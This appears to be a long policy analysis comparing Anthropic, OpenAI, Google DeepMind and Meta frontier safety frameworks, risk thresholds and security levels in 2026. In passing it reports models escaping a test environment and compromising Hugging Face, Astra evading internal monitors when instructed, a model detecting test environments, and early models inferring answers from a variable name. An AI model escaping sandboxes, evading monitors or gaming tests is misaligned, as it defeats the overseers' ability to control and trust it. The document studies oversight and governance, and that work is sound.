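Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. The company calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. It may revise a goal, but says it will try not to lower one just because it has failed to reach it.

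One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security. On 2 April 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it had launched them. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Outsiders can easily understand a goal to launch something, but a company can meet it without making its weights harder to steal. A more demanding goal is to develop a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do together.

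### The Risk Reports

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's released models, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the company has already reported. For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains. It then explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public version.

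The second report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of a written safety argument, with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe unnoticed misalignment, and it depends on four further claims about earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the results of tests. The seventh is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. A critic can say exactly which claim fails, which isn't possible with an ISO certificate. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned AI "low", up from "very low" in February.

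Anthropic also disclosed in the August report that it had run its models for eleven months without bioweapon classifiers on conversations with contractors, a total of 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, so February's argument had relied on a safeguard that was missing from part of the company's own traffic. Anthropic now raised its February rating for this risk, though not above "low". An inspector using a simple checklist to confirm that the classifiers ran on every route to the model would probably have found the gap sooner. But the public might never have learned of it without the policy's requirement to report such lapses.

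### Outside reviewers

Anthropic must commission an external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. It must also commission one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They assess whether the reasoning is sound, which goes much further than the company's annual procedural review. Anthropic did not class any model in its first two Risk Reports as highly capable, but it arranged external reviews of parts of both reports.

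METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the February report's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from automated research (METR 2026). It found that the evidence in the report didn't establish this conclusion, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had carried out a survey would have missed these problems.

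The terms of these reviews were weaker than those in the policy. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August report. It used neither right, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They worked only from the internal Risk Report, without wider access to the company's data.

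### Has AI doubled the pace of AI progress?

The threshold for automated AI research is the hardest test of the new design so far, because Anthropic had to apply it as the evidence was changing. A company can cross this threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI could cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three parts:

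1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
2. Automated research is a plausible cause of much of that increase, as opposed to, say, more staff or computing power.
3. The trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

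In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a 9-fold gain overall. A company progressing twice as fast would make two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Anthropic has reworded this definition twice. The February version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is a much higher threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to meet it. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they might have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers'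 work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, output grows with the square root of the work. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast.

The threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross it by making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, if something else slowed progress enough that the overall rate stayed constant or fell. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

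Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes. But each one ruled out a reading under which the threshold would have triggered earlier, and Anthropic also judges whether it has crossed the threshold. Outsiders can at least see this, because Anthropic records its changes publicly. The threshold was also an objective that included a number, 2, but this still left it largely unclear what Anthropic should measure.

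### A factor of 1.97

In the public August report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2. Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2.

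METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year (9^1.97) instead of 81-fold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate for the period since October 2025 was roughly 2, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. In the same example, that range gives a gain of anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. These measurements are too rough to tell whether a company is just above or just below 2.

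In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public findings up to October that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. The later date may explain part of the disagreement.

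Few outsiders can judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state that the redactions affected important evidence. A second opinion from people who had seen the data is a real improvement on relying on Anthropic alone, but the public couldn't check it.

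### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.

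| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the past had failed to notice an acceleration in time |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
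| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, though they look contradictory, because the system card assesses one model, while the second amendment is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy allows for this by using the words "observe or expect". Zinner gives a good reason to include expectations. By the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened, so a company that waits for proof will act late.

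But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR says the redactions also prevented it from sharing forecasts for future models. The most important determination yet under the policy appeared in a prospectus nine days before the company's stock market debut, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have been so explicit in the prospectus because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors there.

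### What the threshold required

For this threshold, Anthropic's plan includes the security research it launched in the spring, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and stronger attacks on its own safeguards. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Risk Reports are to cover progress on this work, and at least one outside expert is to review them.

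The strictest clauses seem not to have applied yet. A full external review is mandatory only if the Trust asks for one or a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. One commitment to delay also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will develop very soon, but only if no rival is close. On a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold without having to stop anything. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

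Under version 2, uncertainty about biological weapons was enough to require ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Version 3's threshold for automated research is equally uncertain, but the consequences of crossing it are much less definite.

### The training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided it needed better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

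Anthropic took several other steps at about the same time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

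Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's actions as "voluntary and unilateral". These actions went beyond what version 3.4 required, so a policy that leaves a lot to judgement didn't prevent a cautious decision. They also complicate Anthropic's argument about competition, because the company didn't wait for its rivals before accepting a delay that Amodei called very substantial. But a six-week delay is easier for a company to bear than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Amodei announced the delay with an expected end date but no test that the improved security and alignment would have to pass.

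Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, in the same essay, he proposes a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The law would be close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, except that it would bind every developer.

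## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra model

OpenAI still promises that if one of its models reaches the highest level of danger, the company will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February 2026. OpenAI's promise is part of its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI first had to apply the rules for the highest level in August 2026, to a model called Astra.

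The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rated models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity, persuasion and "model autonomy". Version 2 (2025) removed the two lowest levels because they had made no practical difference, and left persuasion to other company policies. It also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, a method OpenAI now considered flawed. Version 2 has two thresholds in each of three "tracked categories".

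| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to make known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Breaks into many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
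| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The first Critical test for cybersecurity is whether a model can develop "functional zero-day exploits" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.

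### Tests, safeguards and who decides

OpenAI runs automated tests on each new model and sets a score, called an indicative threshold, for each test in advance. If the results are unclear, it can add slower tests such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since attackers may later find better methods. The final decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score above or below the threshold doesn't determine it alone.

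A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI groups possible safeguards by the claim they would support, such as that users can't extract the dangerous ability, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It stresses that its examples are not a definitive checklist. This part of the framework closely resembles ISO/IEC 27002, which also lists suggested measures under the purpose they serve. The security controls for High models are compulsory, but most are as general as those in the ISO catalogue. They include encryption, regular outside audits and strict limits on access.

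A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, but version 2 doesn't describe them. OpenAI instead wrote in the table of safeguards that it would halt further development until it had specified them. It expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but no outside body has to approve it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

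OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called version 2 clearly better than the first, especially in covering misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so they commit the company to little. The objection is fair, since a developer that accepted a 20% chance of its safeguards failing could still describe the risk as sufficiently minimized.

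### The exception for careless rivals

OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

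The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use an equally capable one without any. But "meaningfully" is vague. Suppose ten developers release such models in turn, and each release raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5% of its current level. Each developer could dismiss its own contribution as small, yet together they would raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The requirement to be more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because even weak safeguards satisfy it when the rival has none.

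Anthropic's commitments to delay also depend on competitors, but OpenAI applies the strict requirement by default and has to announce any departure from it, so outsiders can at least look for an announcement. OpenAI doesn't invoke the exception in its announcements about Astra.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and better protection for the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, testing and ordinary work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows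 Astra over critical cyber risk*, described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already tightening its controls after other models escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring software checks the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step, and passes suspicious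 cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring increases the computing needed for the activity it covers by roughly 20%.

Unlike the framework's own text on Critical models, these measures contain numbers that an outsider with access could check. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework.

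OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The last two tests in this table come from Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

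| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software that resembles parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack operations | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

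The most direct evidence came from tests by OpenAI's experts, who gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, but no ideas or directions. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took 12 more hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

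Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. OpenAI therefore had to decide what counts as "hardened" and whether a few successful attacks show that a model could break into "many" systems. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have made a respectable argument from Irregular's findings, but OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

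The system card gives an indicative threshold for every biology test but seems to give none for the cyber tests. The biology thresholds still require judgement. In one Critical-level test, a model predicts how changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI admits that setting such a threshold is difficult. It also retired an older test, partly because some early versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that exactly one of five answers was correct.

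### What a perfect score can show

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, then tries to build an attack on the unfixed version. It gets five attempts and partial credit for intermediate steps. If any attempt lets it run code of its choice, it receives full marks for that flaw.

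A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra solved all 41 ExploitBench tasks, so the benchmark can't show whether Astra only just managed them or could have solved much harder ones, and the next model can't score any higher. Nor does the perfect score show that Astra would solve every task of this kind, since a model able to solve 93% of such tasks would still solve all 41 about one time in twenty (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05).

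OpenAI also suspects that the score is inflated because Astra's training data included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and attacked through a different one it had seen in training. Such an attack would still be useful to a real attacker, but it shows knowledge of past flaws more than skill with new ones. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

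The perfect score still has some value, because it meant OpenAI could no longer cite a low score as evidence that Astra was below the Critical threshold. But it couldn't establish that Astra was above the threshold, since ExploitBench supplies the flaws and the Critical definition requires a model to find unknown ones. Anthropic had the same problem in biology, where its models passed the quick tests, so it needed slower, more realistic ones.

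A saturated test is also useful for checking safeguards. If the unprotected model can solve every task, any failure by the protected model probably comes from the safeguards. OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks, and none produced a qualifying attack on ExploitBench. Failures on a harder benchmark would be less informative, because the task might just have been too difficult.

### The terms of release

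OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. In the company's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate a flaw with a working attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Security staff need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to repair first, so the restriction puts those outside the programme at a real disadvantage. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

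Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms tried to defeat the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and then countered them.

A separate monitor looks for actions that a user hasn't authorised and can stop the task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the monitor may also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. It works alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra was much less likely to break safety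 restrictions in its tests.

### What the threshold changed

The threshold a model reached clearly led to some of the safeguards OpenAI applied to it. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, a stricter rule than it applied to other models. Two smaller models followed later in September. OpenAI rated them High and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6.

Some of the slowdown would probably have happened without a framework, so it is harder to credit all of it to the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing to improve security. OpenAI's September account places the two-week training pause after the July incident.

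OpenAI's staff and leadership made each of the main judgements: that they couldn't rule out the capability, that Astra had reached the threshold, and that the safeguards were good enough. The public can read a summary of the argument about safeguards, but the full report that informed the decision is internal.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical cyber model, and OpenAI settled the requirements while it was preparing to release one. This gap made stopping the default and gave the company a strong reason to work quickly on protection. But it also let a company eager to resume decide what it had to do first. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, critics could compare the old text with the new, but OpenAI had no earlier standard for Critical safeguards to compare against.

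OpenAI also did not halt all development. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted the largest run before formally designating Astra as Critical. This may comply with a literal reading of version 2, which requires a halt only if a model has reached Critical, not if it might have. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, by contrast, failing to rule out a dangerous capability had the same consequences as finding it. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to halt all development from 7 August until it had specified its safeguards.

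Anthropic responded in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Three months later, it delayed training its next model. Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping.

### The promised rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says the framework mostly dates from 2023. Its thresholds were still usable in 2026, since OpenAI could apply the April 2025 definition of Critical to Astra unchanged, but its tests became outdated much faster. OpenAI retired both of its established cyber tests for the High level because they were saturated, only seven months after it first released a model rated High in cybersecurity. The framework requires a review at least once a year, which is too infrequent for tests that lose their usefulness in months.

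In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have published a rewritten version by mid-November. It said it planned to bring the new safeguards together across training and release, and to better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. Most of what it has published since August concerns safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges them by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. *Safety*, the company's list of safety posts, also includes a 9 November announcement of a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

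Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, considered the 20% overhead of monitoring the most concrete part of the August announcement. A new version of the framework could turn such measures into standing requirements, which would make it harder for OpenAI to drop them quietly when computing power is scarce. It could also add Critical safeguards for biology and self-improvement, which Version 2 still lacks. OpenAI has started work on those for biology. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and is drawing up a list of safeguards before a model needs them.

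## Google DeepMind, Meta and the comparative studies

Anthropic's first policy named five tasks and a pass mark, but few frontier safety frameworks are so exact. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December of that year. Nine set capability thresholds. METR identifies only two, from xAI and Magic, as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and xAI says it "may utilize" its numbers. Microsoft prefers to describe its thresholds in words, because verbal descriptions can fit different models while the science of risk assessment is still developing.

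Google DeepMind and Meta also describe dangerous capabilities in words. Both promise to test for them, but neither commits to a fixed set of tests.

| Layer | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Seven levels of capability | A substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe |
| Evaluation | Compulsory before the first general release of a new frontier model, with tests that Google chooses | Compulsory before release, with tests that Meta chooses |
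| Safeguard | A recommended level of security for most thresholds, and a process for choosing other safeguards | Measures that depend on the risk rating two executives assign |

### Google's capability levels

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, the fourth edition in 23 months. Rijo (2026) found in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that it was still the newest version in late September.

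Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built mainly around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The change log mentions several TCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the text defines only one.

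| Subject | Tier | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | TCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm | None stated |
| Weapons | CCL | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | CCL | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
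| Manipulation (exploratory) | CCL | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable result | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control | None stated |
| Speeding up AI research | CCL | Make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, as shown by actual use | Level 3 |
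| Automating AI research | CCL | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Level 4 |

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the new tier because it makes Google manage risks before they become severe, but objects that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. Suppose a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 200 people. Two careful assessors could disagree about which weapons level it had reached. The level matters because a model at a CCL needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, while a model at a TCL needs only an ordinary assessment of the remaining risk.

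Google judges how close a model is to each CCL mainly through "early warning evaluations", which test for specific threats. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power so that the results reflect the systems other people are likely to build with it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Crossing this threshold triggers a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.

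This alert threshold serves the same purpose as the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, but Google gives no number for it. Omitting the number avoids false precision, but outsiders can't tell from the framework where an alert threshold is or whether Google has moved it.

Google treats evidence about AI research differently from evidence about weapons advice, with good reason. Attackers may try much harder than Google's testers to get weapons advice out of a model, so those tests have to be cautious. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside tests.

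### A model at the alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, gives a result for all seven levels. The model reached none of them but did reach the alert thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

For weapons, experts who tried to extract dangerous advice got modestly more from the model than from the web. Some obtained accurate, usable information on every stage of both scenarios they tested, which was enough to reach the alert threshold. Google still placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. The need for steering is relevant because this CCL concerns people with limited resources, who may not know what to ask. But the card, which Google published alongside a longer report, doesn't give the scores or the result that would have led Google to a different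 conclusion. For cyberattacks, the card gives the conclusion but no reason.

Google also ruled out the lower weapons level, the TCL, "with reasonable confidence". This is puzzling, because a model that comes close to enabling severe harm would normally have passed the level for significant harm already. Google may use different scenarios for the two levels, but the definitions are too similar for a reader to tell.

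Gemini 3.7 Flash could correctly detect when it was in a test environment, but Google placed it below the TCL for stealth because it couldn't get around the restrictions there. A model that detects a test might behave differently in it, which makes all the other results a little less reliable.

Google released the model with updated safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse, even though it had reached no CCL. On 30 September, Google withheld its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The framework allows Google to treat a small release as less risky than a public one.

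Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but with "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Anthropic reported the following month that it had met its threshold for automated research. The two findings are hard to compare because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress and Google's is a "substantial" acceleration.

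### RAND's five security levels

The levels in the last column of Google's table come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND defines each of the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, and suggests measures for reaching it.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of measures |
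|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions such as software updates and secure logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Thorough use of standard industry practice |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a programme against insider threats |
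| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Much stronger isolation of the weights and tighter security at data centres |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Extreme isolation, and secure hardware that still needs development |

RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

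RAND's design closely resembles that of ISO/IEC 27002. RAND states what a group of measures should achieve, suggests the measures, and leaves security teams free to use others. Google's framework quotes RAND's warning that the measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, RAND adds a benchmark that the organisation doesn't write itself. Two developers that claim SL3 both claim to stop the same attackers. An outside team could test the claim by giving ten professionals $1 million and several months to steal a harmless file stored exactly like the weights. A successful theft would show that the claim is false, while a failed attempt would make it more believable, though another team might still succeed.

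The yardstick also stays useful as attacks improve. OpenAI's Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's protections, so $1 million probably buys a much stronger attack in 2026 than it did when RAND wrote its list. A developer that installed every SL3 measure on the list in 2024, and has kept them all but added nothing since, may no longer be at SL3.

### How Google uses the levels

Google adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. It recommends its own level, 2+, for its three misuse CCLs, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The additional measures "may include" dedicated insider risk teams, background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team. The previous version recommended SL2. Google made this change eleven months after Anthropic narrowed its own security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

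It isn't clear how far 2+ goes beyond 2. RAND assigns attacks by insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL3. Google justifies stopping short of SL3 for the weapons CCL by arguing that the people the model would help most are unlikely to mount a theft at that level. This overlooks the possibility that a capable group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them. The standard would be easier to check if Google had specified which attackers 2+ should stop.

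The levels are also recommendations to the whole industry. Google can accept a lower level of security for its own model if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models no better. It can also do so if it decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google argues that strict security hinders innovation and achieves little unless every developer adopts it. OpenAI's exception for careless rivals rests on similar reasoning, but if every developer used its rivals as the standard, none would have to improve. RAND's levels provide a way to check whether a company has reached SL3, but don't require it to try.

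### From catastrophe to safeguard at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, works backwards from catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta identifies threat scenarios that could lead to it, then the abilities a model would need to make those scenarios possible. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, which was added in version 2.

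METR quotes one of the outcomes in Meta's first version, the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. In one threat scenario under this outcome, small groups of such people become able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. Under version 2, a model that might make this scenario possible would go through the following process.

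1. Meta estimates what the model will be able to do by comparing it with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies'.
2. During training, it monitors the abilities that the scenario requires. Once the model does well enough on relevant tasks, specialists try to obtain dangerous help from it.
3. Meta bases its risk assessment on a version without safety measures, with the tools that users could give it.
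4. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. The rating determines which measures the model needs before release.
5. Meta applies safeguards and tests them. For this scenario, it might block help with failed experiments on dangerous organisms and look for accounts that keep asking.
6. It assesses how much the protected model still contributes to the scenario. One of the two executives then approves the release, asks for more evidence or demands better safeguards.
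7. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" with its test results and reasoning, and explains any redactions as far as it safely can.

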